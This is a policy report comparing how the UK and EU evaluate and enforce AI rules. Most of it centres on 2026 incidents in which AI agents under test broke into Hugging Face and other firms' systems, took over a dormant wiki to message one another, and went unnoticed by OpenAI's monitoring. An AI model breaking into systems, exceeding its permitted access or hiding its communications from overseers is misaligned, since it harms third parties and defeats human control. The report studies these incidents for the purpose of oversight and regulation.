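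In March 2023, the UK government also set out a schedule for evaluating the rules themselves. Within a year, it would publish proposals for measuring success, including the data it would use and any "thresholds or triggers" for further action. It would then publish a first evaluation report on how well the five principles were working, whether regulators had issued guidance and whether the UK needed new legislation.

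The government never settled publicly on its measures. Some possible ones show how difficult the choice was:

| Question | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Are people safer? | Complaints about AI that regulators uphold | The number may rise because more people know how to complain |
| Are the rules clear? | Share of firms that can name the regulators for their product | A firm can know its regulator and still misunderstand the rules |
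| Are the costs reasonable? | Hours that firms spend on compliance | It leaves out firms that gave up on a product |
| Do regulators act? | Investigations opened and completed | A regulator can choose many easy cases and avoid a hard one |
| Does the framework adapt? | Time between finding a gap in the rules and closing it | A delay may be Parliament's fault and not the framework's |

A raw count can also mislead when AI use is growing. Suppose upheld complaints about recruitment software double from 500 to 1,000 a year, while the number of applications it screens rises from one million to four million. Complaints per million applications have still fallen, from 500 to 250. Calculating that rate requires knowing how often employers use the software, and no regulator routinely collects that figure.

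Even a falling rate would not prove that the framework had worked. Developers might have improved their software for commercial reasons, or rejected applicants might have stopped complaining because complaints never helped. The UK government reported that most respondents to its white paper consultation said existing ways to seek redress for harm from AI were inadequate, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that people are being treated fairly.

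A better evaluation would combine complaints with direct tests. Researchers could send the same set of made-up applications to recruitment products every year and publish how the results varied by sex and ethnicity. This would resemble the repeated testing of face recognition that Whittlestone and Clark recommended. It would not depend on applicants knowing that software had rejected them.

### What the regulators' 2024 updates could reveal

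When the UK government asked regulators for updates on AI by 30 April 2024, it already had evidence that some of them lacked the skills they needed. Its research for the white paper had found gaps at "many, but not all" regulators. Some lacked people who understood the technology, or who knew how companies were using it to change their markets. Others struggled to share knowledge internally or work with other regulators. In February 2024 the government said that some regulators had the right expertise while others were "less prepared".

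Some regulators had also told the government that they might lack the legal basis to take the five principles into account. Ministers said they would use the updates to help decide whether to give regulators a legal duty to do so.

Each regulator decided the form and content of its update, so one could list every AI specialist by grade while another wrote a paragraph about its commitment to training. This respected the regulators' independence but made it hard to add up their answers or tell which regulator most needed help.

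The other weakness was the choice of regulators. The 14 bodies included the regulators for nuclear safety, exams, legal services, equality and data protection, but not the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which the government's recruitment example had relied on a year earlier. Ministers encouraged other regulators to publish updates, but a small body with no AI staff is the least likely to do so.

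Regulators also had reasons both to admit and to hide a lack of skills. Admitting it might help a regulator's case for a share of the £10 million fund, but companies would also learn that nobody was likely to inspect their software. The government could have reduced this problem by asking every regulator the same few factual questions, such as how many staff could test an AI system, how many investigations had involved one, and which cases the regulator had dropped because it lacked the power to pursue them.

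### How the EU checks on national authorities

This problem is harder for the EU, because 27 countries enforce the rules for most AI systems. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) explains that each country must have two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate AI systems and impose fines, and it serves as the country's single point of contact. A notifying authority approves the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale.

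In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, 19 countries were missing from the Commission's list of contact points. According to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), Denmark had still not named its national supervisor in August 2026, and Danes had no national authority to take their complaints about AI systems.

The count is a good first test because it is easy to check, but it is a weak measure of how well a country can enforce the Act. A government could name an authority on time but give it only two employees, and another could be late because it was setting up a better one.

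Countries have also organised the work in different ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the communications commissioner does all three jobs in Cyprus, while Finland has spread supervision among existing bodies such as its energy, transport and medicines agencies. A Finnish inspector may understand medical devices well but have no colleague who knows machine learning, while the Cypriot office could have staff who know machine learning but not medical devices. In March, *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that officials saw a risk of inconsistent enforcement and no quick solution.

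The duties are also varied. *Responsibilities of the Member States* (Mohrs and Zenner, 2024) lists, among other duties, registering notifications about the use of live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places. The same authority might also have to deal with a faulty recruitment tool.

Article 70 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each EU country to report to the Commission every two years on its national authorities' money and staff, and to assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the Board, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for naming the authorities, so many countries would have had to assess the resources of authorities they had not yet chosen.

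Member states also compare experiences in person at Board meetings. In November 2026, they described their work on sandboxes, banned practices and the appointment of authorities, according to the European Commission. The chair of that meeting came from the country holding the Council's presidency, which changes every six months. Under new rules, the Board will elect its chair for two years, which will give the chair more time to follow up with countries that haven't appointed authorities.

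The delay has done less damage than it might have, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. But authorities need to recruit and train inspectors before then, and the bans on certain AI practices already apply.

### Can an office evaluate its own work?

The Commission must also review the AI Act as a whole, including its own part in enforcing it. Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets these deadlines:

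| What the Commission must review | First deadline | How often afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Within a year of the Act's entry into force | Every year |
| The AI Office's powers and resources | 2 August 2028 | No repeat required |
| The system of supervision, including national authorities' resources and fines | 2 August 2028 | Every four years |
| The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it | 2 August 2029 | Every four years |
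| How enforcement has worked in the first years | 2 August 2031 | No repeat required |

AI can change a lot in four years, but the EU can give the Office more powers without waiting for these reviews. It did so in 2026 through the Omnibus. That was quick, but it meant that legislators widened the Office's job before anyone had formally evaluated its existing work.

The Commission can be criticized for assessing its own work, because it will judge whether its own Office should have more money and power and whether an independent agency should take over. The British plan had the same weakness.

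The objection is right about the incentives, but a self-evaluation can still be useful because readers can allow for a bias if they know which way it runs. If the Commission concludes that its Office needs a bigger budget, they should ask for the evidence. They can give more weight to a finding that an independent agency would do better, because the Commission had an incentive to avoid that conclusion.

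The triggers in the British plan would have been a stronger safeguard, because a bad result is much harder to explain away when everyone knows beforehand what counts as one. For example, ministers could have announced that they would introduce the legal duty on regulators if fewer than half of the 14 had issued guidance on AI after a year.

The UK government published no evaluation of its own work, so it cannot be accused of judging that work too generously. The Commission has less room to avoid reporting, because the law requires it to send its reports to the Parliament and the Council by fixed dates, and legislators will know if one is late.

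A British law could require the same and give the job to a body outside the responsible department, such as the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament. Its auditors would need comparable figures from regulators, so regulators would first have to use a common reporting form.

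## The 2026 agent break-ins as a test of the EU office

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems, though neither developer had set out to attack anyone. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and Anthropic's got into the systems of three companies.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The rules it enforces are meant to deal with this kind of danger. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

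### How the Commission found out

The victim, Hugging Face, gave the first public account. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July.

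Stan reported on 28 July that Brando Benifei had complained about the Hugging Face case, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official said three days later that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public and would send more information.

Both accounts could be true. Benifei sits in the Parliament, and a private briefing for the Commission does not automatically reach members of the Parliament. The officials did not say how much notice they had received. Hugging Face's announcement had been public for five days before OpenAI came forward, and nobody has said whether the Commission knew during those days that OpenAI was responsible.

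Benifei's complaint is therefore weak evidence that the Commission knew nothing. It is stronger as a criticism of how the information spread, because legislators had to wait for OpenAI's announcement, as did other companies that wanted to check whether the same agents had attacked them.

### Two more incidents and a public warning

Outside researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

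On 7 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the company filed it. Such reports are due "without undue delay", and the filing date could show whether OpenAI told the Office when it learned of the problem or only after the researchers had.

Euractiv reported on 18 September, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's statement is better evidence, since both Reuters and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) carried it. Euractiv may have relied on information that predated OpenAI's report.

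On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had also targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had not received a formal report.

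At the Commission's daily press briefing the same day, Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their most advanced models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

It is hard to tell how much the warning achieved. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. But it had already promised a disclosure framework on 5 September, and the companies were also under pressure from current and former employees who had spoken publicly about safety.

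### Three rounds of questions

Reports give different dates for the Commission's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The likeliest explanation is that they describe different rounds of questions.

According to Cornelißen, the general requests of 24 August went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been talking to the Commission since July, so the Office may well have left them out. In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a request.

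By mid-October, the Office had sent these two companies a second round of requests, which concerned the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported this on 14 October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

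Some of the confusion comes from a speech Virkkunen gave in Dublin the same day. She said the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name any company. Those subjects match the August letters, so she was probably referring to those letters, though news reports combined the speech with the story about OpenAI and Anthropic.

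The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to an article summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg dated the requests to October and said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations. That resembles a question from November. Either the Commission asked twice, perhaps because the first answers were incomplete, or Bloomberg treated the two rounds as one.

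The victims' location could affect the case, because the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk concerns risks "at Union level". Cornelißen links the wiki to Graz, in Austria, so at least one of the sites was probably in the EU. But the misuse of a dormant wiki is a poor example of large-scale harm, and a company could argue that it falls far short of a systemic risk.

### What the Commission can do next

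On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" both companies' replies. The Commission had not announced any proceedings when Stanciuc relayed the story on 6 December.

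Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. It would then have several options, starting with corrective measures under Article 93 of the Act. The Commission can require a company to:

- comply with the basic duties that apply to all general-purpose models;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
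- restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The second option could slow the Commission down because the Office would first have to evaluate the model, and it is not known to have done so for either company.

The Office usually holds a structured dialogue with the company before such an order, according to Cornelißen. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. OpenAI or Anthropic might, for example, promise to keep tests of dangerous capabilities off the internet and let outsiders verify that they do. Such commitments could come much sooner than a fine and would directly address the cause of the break-ins.

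Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its ultimate power is to impose fines. Article 93 contradicts the first claim. Scannell made a stronger point when he added that a restriction might not matter if people could still reach the model online.

A recall would also be a poor fit for the Hugging Face case. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model it had never released, so there would be nothing to recall. The Commission could restrict a related model that OpenAI does sell, but it would have to show that this model was dangerous too.

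Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The range in Foo goes up to 7% of turnover because it includes fines for other breaches of the Act, such as using a banned AI practice.

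Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to fine the companies, so the companies could argue that it cannot punish them for what they did before then. The Commission could avoid that argument by focusing on later conduct, such as a late incident report or a failure to fix weaknesses that the break-ins exposed.

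The Commission might find it easier to punish a misleading answer to its questions than the break-ins. It would still have to show that its questions were relevant to duties under the Act, but both companies sell models that those duties clearly cover.

Politics may also affect the decision. Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under another digital law. The Commission also runs EU trade policy, so the people who decide on a fine must consider the American response. There is no evidence that this concern has delayed the case, but an independent agency would have had less reason to consider the American response.

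### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers models developed and used only for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this exemption is narrow, so it would be hard to use for a model that a company also hopes to sell. The dispute is therefore mainly about Article 2(8).

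In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market, while this model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters adds that the gap is structural, because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release. In aviation, which faced a similar problem, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones.

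The facts may weaken this argument. OpenAI said two of its models were involved, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, according to DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms. OpenAI therefore already had duties for that model. But if the unreleased model did most of the damage, the Commission would have to work out what each model did, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

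The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act should not become a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The companies could reply that they intended to run contained tests, and that legislators meant the exclusion to apply to planned trials, not accidents.

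The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its guidelines already say internal use can count if it affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that broke into a database of European patients' records might meet that condition, but one that posted messages on an abandoned wiki probably wouldn't.

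Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's answer was "not enough for legal certainty". A company planning a test next month can't tell from the answer whether the Act applies.

The Commission could instead rely on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

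This argument depends on whether the duty applies to the company as a whole or to each model separately. If it applies to the company, a developer that already sells an advanced model in Europe must also manage the risks of developing the next one. If it applies to each model, the duty does not begin until that model is on the market, and "development" might mean only work on new versions of a model already on sale.

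The company reading fits the law's purpose better, since an agent can do as much damage the day before its release as the day after. The model reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, which refers to testing models "prior to" their release. Even the company reading would not cover a developer that had not yet sold an advanced model in Europe, however dangerous its tests were.

Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Lagodinsky also thinks the Act should be enough, but says it will need updating if the exemption turns out to cover agents that escape from a test. Formal proceedings could produce a ruling on the question, though probably only after years in court.

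### What each channel contributed

OpenAI filed incident reports on Hugging Face and the wiki, but the public knows of no report on RubyGems, where OpenAI disputes the most serious claim. This fits Euractiv's suspicion that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. But a company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring system missed the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which was discovered only indirectly, about two months later.

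People outside OpenAI were the first to speak publicly about all three of its incidents. Most of them cannot use the EU's complaint channels, and Hugging Face went to the police. The AI Office could fix this cheaply by accepting reports from victims and security researchers, who in this case would have given it information OpenAI had not yet made public.

The whistleblower tool was already open when these incidents happened. If OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks, other employees probably did too, and any of them could have told the Office. The Commission has not said whether anyone did.

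The scientific panel was supposed to help before the Office had its full powers. In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts for the following year, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the members until June 2026, so the panel had nobody to send alerts for ten of those 12 months. Since then the panel has been more useful as a source of advice. On 9 October it held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission, and members suggested questions for the companies.

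The documents that companies routinely send the Office were of limited use. A company does not have to submit a model report until it releases the model, so the Office could not expect one for OpenAI's internal research model.

Formal requests can fill that gap, but they have been slow. The Office had had its powers for about ten weeks when news emerged that it had sent the two companies questions about the break-ins. In November it was still asking how many incidents there had been, which suggests it doubted that its own list was complete. The Office should learn things from the replies that no outsider could find out, but it has no easy way to check what the companies say.

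Testing the models would be a partial check. The EU spent months asking for Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those tests can show what those two models can do, but not what a different, unreleased model did at Hugging Face in July. For that, the Office would need OpenAI's own test records.

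## Proposals to give UK monitoring legal powers

The EU's AI Office can order OpenAI to hand over its test records, while AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, can only ask for them. This voluntary arrangement came under strain in 2026, when AI agents broke into real organisations and leading developers hesitated to share their newest models. By December, ministers, backbench MPs, peers and two parliamentary committees had suggested ways to give British monitoring some legal force.

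### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in the House of Lords to create an AI Authority. Its tasks would have closely followed the white paper's central functions: looking for gaps between regulators, monitoring risks across the economy, scanning for new ones and evaluating whether the framework was working. Unlike the central functions, these tasks would have been set out in an act of Parliament, so ministers could not have dropped them without asking Parliament to change the law.

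The bill also went further than the white paper by requiring anyone training an AI model to give the Authority a record of the third-party data they used, and requiring businesses to let accredited outsiders audit their AI. The audit duty covered any business that developed, deployed or used AI, which could include both OpenAI and a small shop with a booking chatbot, so a small authority would have had trouble deciding which businesses to check first.

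Lord Holmes introduced the bill as a private member's bill, which means it did not come from the government. Few such bills become law. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He tried again in March 2025, also without success.

### Why voluntary access came under pressure

AISI had trouble getting access to models almost from the start. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The companies that refused had agreed to such tests at the November 2023 summit, so the committee wanted the next government to name them.

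Publicly naming a company that breaks a voluntary agreement is about the strongest penalty available. It may work on a developer that cares about its reputation in Britain, but a minister who hopes to see that developer's next model has a reason not to name the company.

When OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly held back new models in September 2026, ministers also had to deal with the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes Trump's executive order of June 2026, under which companies can voluntarily give the US government a preview of certain models before any "trusted partner" gets one. A classified threshold determines which models qualify. An American company that wants to help AISI might therefore have to wait, and the British public would not know which models were delayed.

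Pressure to legislate grew over the same weeks. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) links this pressure to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and to reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

Ministers resisted at first. In a letter on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said there was no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The minister argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a leading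 language model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. According to Breese, a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a ban on training. Even if Narayan's argument were right, it would leave out most of the problem, because the agents in the news came from American companies, and a British hospital can use an American model over the internet wherever the company trained it.

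### The statement of 12 October

By mid-October the government sounded more ready to act. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and argued that new laws need expert institutions behind them. Narayan recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills.

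A written statement to Parliament the same day set out the plans. Narayan said that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks and confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, but gave AISI no new right to see them.

The government also promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the digital department would plan how to find out what had gone wrong, contain it and help the people affected. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. If an agent were moving through hospital computers at night, for example, officials would need to know whom to call at the company that made it, and what to do if nobody there agreed to switch it off.

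Narayan said the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to get near misses reported, reduce AI risks that run across several organisations, and make sure people learned from AI incidents. The government was also looking at loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight.

The statement's last monitoring proposal was to explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help verify developers' claims. For example, a chip that kept a tamper-proof record of its operations might let an inspector check how much computation a company had used to train a model without seeing the model.

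### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill would update rules on the security of essential services. The existing rules cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services, according to Westminster Brief. The bill would add data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT.

On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would leave ministers largely free to decide when to inspect and test AI companies' systems, or to order developers to run their own tests. Companies that refused could face sanctions. Both accounts could be right, because the government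 may want a broad power for a narrow purpose.

The clause would apply to AI developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. This would be true wherever the developer was based, and even if the customer had built on a model anyone can download.

This fits a cyber security law but leaves gaps. A chatbot that only the public uses may not be a critical supplier to anyone. A model still in the laboratory has no customers, so the clause might not cover one like the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in. It could cover such a model only if a developer that supplied one British power company had to open all its work to inspection, and Smith worries about that kind of breadth.

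The power would belong to the government, and Smith expects politicians to decide on sanctions. Ministers can act quickly, and voters can hold them responsible. But ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain, and could be lenient with one that was about to build a data centre. An independent regulator would be better placed to resist that temptation.

Many details would come later in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry, which makes sense for a technology that changes every few months. Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, so MPs and peers would have to make any amendments before they had seen how the power would work. Smith, who expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine the clause, complained that the government had introduced it at the last main stage for amendments.

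The bill was close to becoming law in early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Who would have to report an incident

Even without the new clause, officials could learn about AI incidents through the bill's ordinary reporting rules. An organisation would have to send a short notification within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The relevant regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would both receive the reports.

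According to Business Quarter, the rules also cover significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. A water company might therefore have to report a break-in that did no damage, which the EU's definition of a serious incident could leave out.

However, these duties fall on the victim. A water company can see that someone has entered its network but may not know that it was an AI agent. The agent's developer could recognise it but would have no duty to report it. In July 2026 Hugging Face reported its break-in five days before OpenAI publicly identified the attacker. A British law limited to operators of essential services could cause a similar delay.

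### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a long hearing on 13 October. MPs first heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later.

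The report lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The EU has dealt with several of them, at least on paper.

| Gap in the UK | Nearest EU equivalent |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and levels of risk | Signatories to the Code of Practice set their own limits |
| No statutory power to access models | The AI Office can demand access for an evaluation |
| No independent verification of safety claims | The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models |
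| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Unclear before a model is on the market |
| No proof of safety required before release | Code signatories report on a model by its release, or shortly afterwards |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Providers must report serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall one |
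| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Open models with systemic risk have the same safety duties as closed ones |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Mostly in other laws, such as the rules on defective products |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An anonymous reporting tool, and legal protection since August 2026 |

The first gap affects most of the others, because an official cannot decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without some idea of how much risk is acceptable. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Otherwise each company decides for its own models.

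A legal right of access to models would stop a company from refusing AISI outright, but the law would also have to define what counts as access. A company could satisfy a vague duty by offering a slow connection to a nearly finished model two days before launch. The EU's regulation on evaluations guards against this by letting the Commission set such details itself.

Access to a model is not enough to independently verify everything a company says about safety. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches 99 of every 100 attempts by an agent to leave a test environment. To check this, an outsider would have to try the software on attempts the developer had not chosen and see how staff responded to the alarms, neither of which is possible through an ordinary connection to the model.

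Outsiders given access to an AI company may not be free to tell the public what they saw. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complains that Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect security, but if the company makes them, readers cannot tell whether the missing text would have helped a hacker or only embarrassed the company. A British law could let an official see the full text and judge whether each redaction is justified.

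**Incident reporting.** The mandatory reports the committee calls for would close the gap left by the cyber bill if developers had to file them. Developers would then have to report what their own agents had done, even when the organisations affected were outside the essential services. Officials could receive reports of the same event from both a water company and a developer, and could notice if only one arrived.

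Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called in September for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" for dangerous systems. In October Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but at present that is only advice.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already proposed something similar as an amendment to the cyber bill. According to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to use the powers the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised and that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this. Parliament's record showed no decision on the amendment, which was awaiting the Commons' report stage.

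Sobel's test would suit an attack in progress, but it would not help if AISI found a dangerous ability in a model a week before release, because no network would yet be compromised. Stopping a release would take a separate power and a different kind of evidence, because officials would be acting on a forecast from test results.

Stopping an existing model can also do harm. If 40 hospitals use the same model to write up patients' notes, stopping it would disrupt doctors' work in all 40 within the hour. A sensible law might let officials restrict the dangerous function before stopping the whole model, and would give the company a quick way to challenge the order in court. An order would come too late for a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, so the committee lists irreversible releases as a separate gap.

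The committee does not expect one law to fill all these gaps. Besides targeted rules, it suggests a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention.

### The government's response so far

The government had not published a formal reply to the committee by early December, though it normally has two months to respond. It was already late with its reply to the human rights committee, which was due on 14 November. That committee had called in September for an AI bill and a new regulator.

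Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave an informal answer on 30 November, at a hearing with the chairs of the Commons committees. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He then proposed four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and AI that serves the public good. The experts might work inside the companies. Byrne told him that the principles echoed the committee's report.

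They do resemble it, but Burnham offered them as the start of an international agreement, not as the contents of a British bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he has "asked" AI companies to be transparent and is "offering" them AISI's help with evaluations, but it does not promise AISI a legal right to see a model. It commits the government to passing the cyber bill, and announces a cabinet committee on AI and another £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

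### Should the body that tests models also police them?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leans against giving AISI itself the missing powers, although that would be the simplest reform. It stresses that AISI is not a regulator, and it wants to protect AISI's ability to recruit and the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on.

The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies would be more candid with AISI. A company might discover, ten days before a launch, that its new model sometimes helps users with a difficult step in making a pathogen. If AISI only tests models, the company has a good reason to call, because AISI's biologists might find the weak point in the safeguards and AISI could not penalise the company. If AISI could also delay the launch or impose a fine, the company's lawyers might advise it to fix the problem quietly first.

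Separation would also let a different body check whether the tests were any good. A body that has tested a model and found no serious problem has a reason to defend that judgement if the model later hurts someone.

One argument against a new regulator is that few people can do this work. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has attracted top technical staff even though it pays less than the private sector. A new regulator would seek the same people on similar pay and might recruit them from AISI, which could leave both teams weak.

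A single body could also act faster. If AISI found a serious danger in a model on the Friday before a Monday launch, a separate regulator would have only the weekend to understand the result, perhaps repeat the test, and reach a decision. The EU put evaluation and enforcement in the same body, the AI Office. The factory inspectors Narayan mentioned are a precedent for combining expertise and enforcement, though he did not suggest turning AISI into an inspectorate.

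The candour argument also has a weakness, because lacking the power to punish companies evidently does not guarantee access to their models. AISI had no such power in September, and two companies still reportedly held back their models.

Where AISI's findings go matters more. Companies will be as guarded with AISI as they would be with a regulator if it passes everything on to one. But if it passes on nothing, officials could know that a model is dangerous while the only body able to stop it does not. Putting the two teams in separate buildings does not resolve this trade-off.

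Britain separates investigation from regulation in air safety. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch works out why a plane crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority decides who may fly. The investigators do not assign blame, but they have legal powers to collect evidence, so they do not rely on an airline's goodwill. Parliament could similarly give AISI a right to see models and records, and give the power to fine or ban to a small regulator instead.

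AISI would then need a published rule on what it must tell the regulator, so that companies would know in advance which conversations were private. It might keep an ordinary weakness confidential for, say, 30 days, but have to tell the regulator at once if a model could help cause mass casualties or had escaped from a test. Companies might still hesitate to call about the worst problems, but AISI would have its own right to investigate those.

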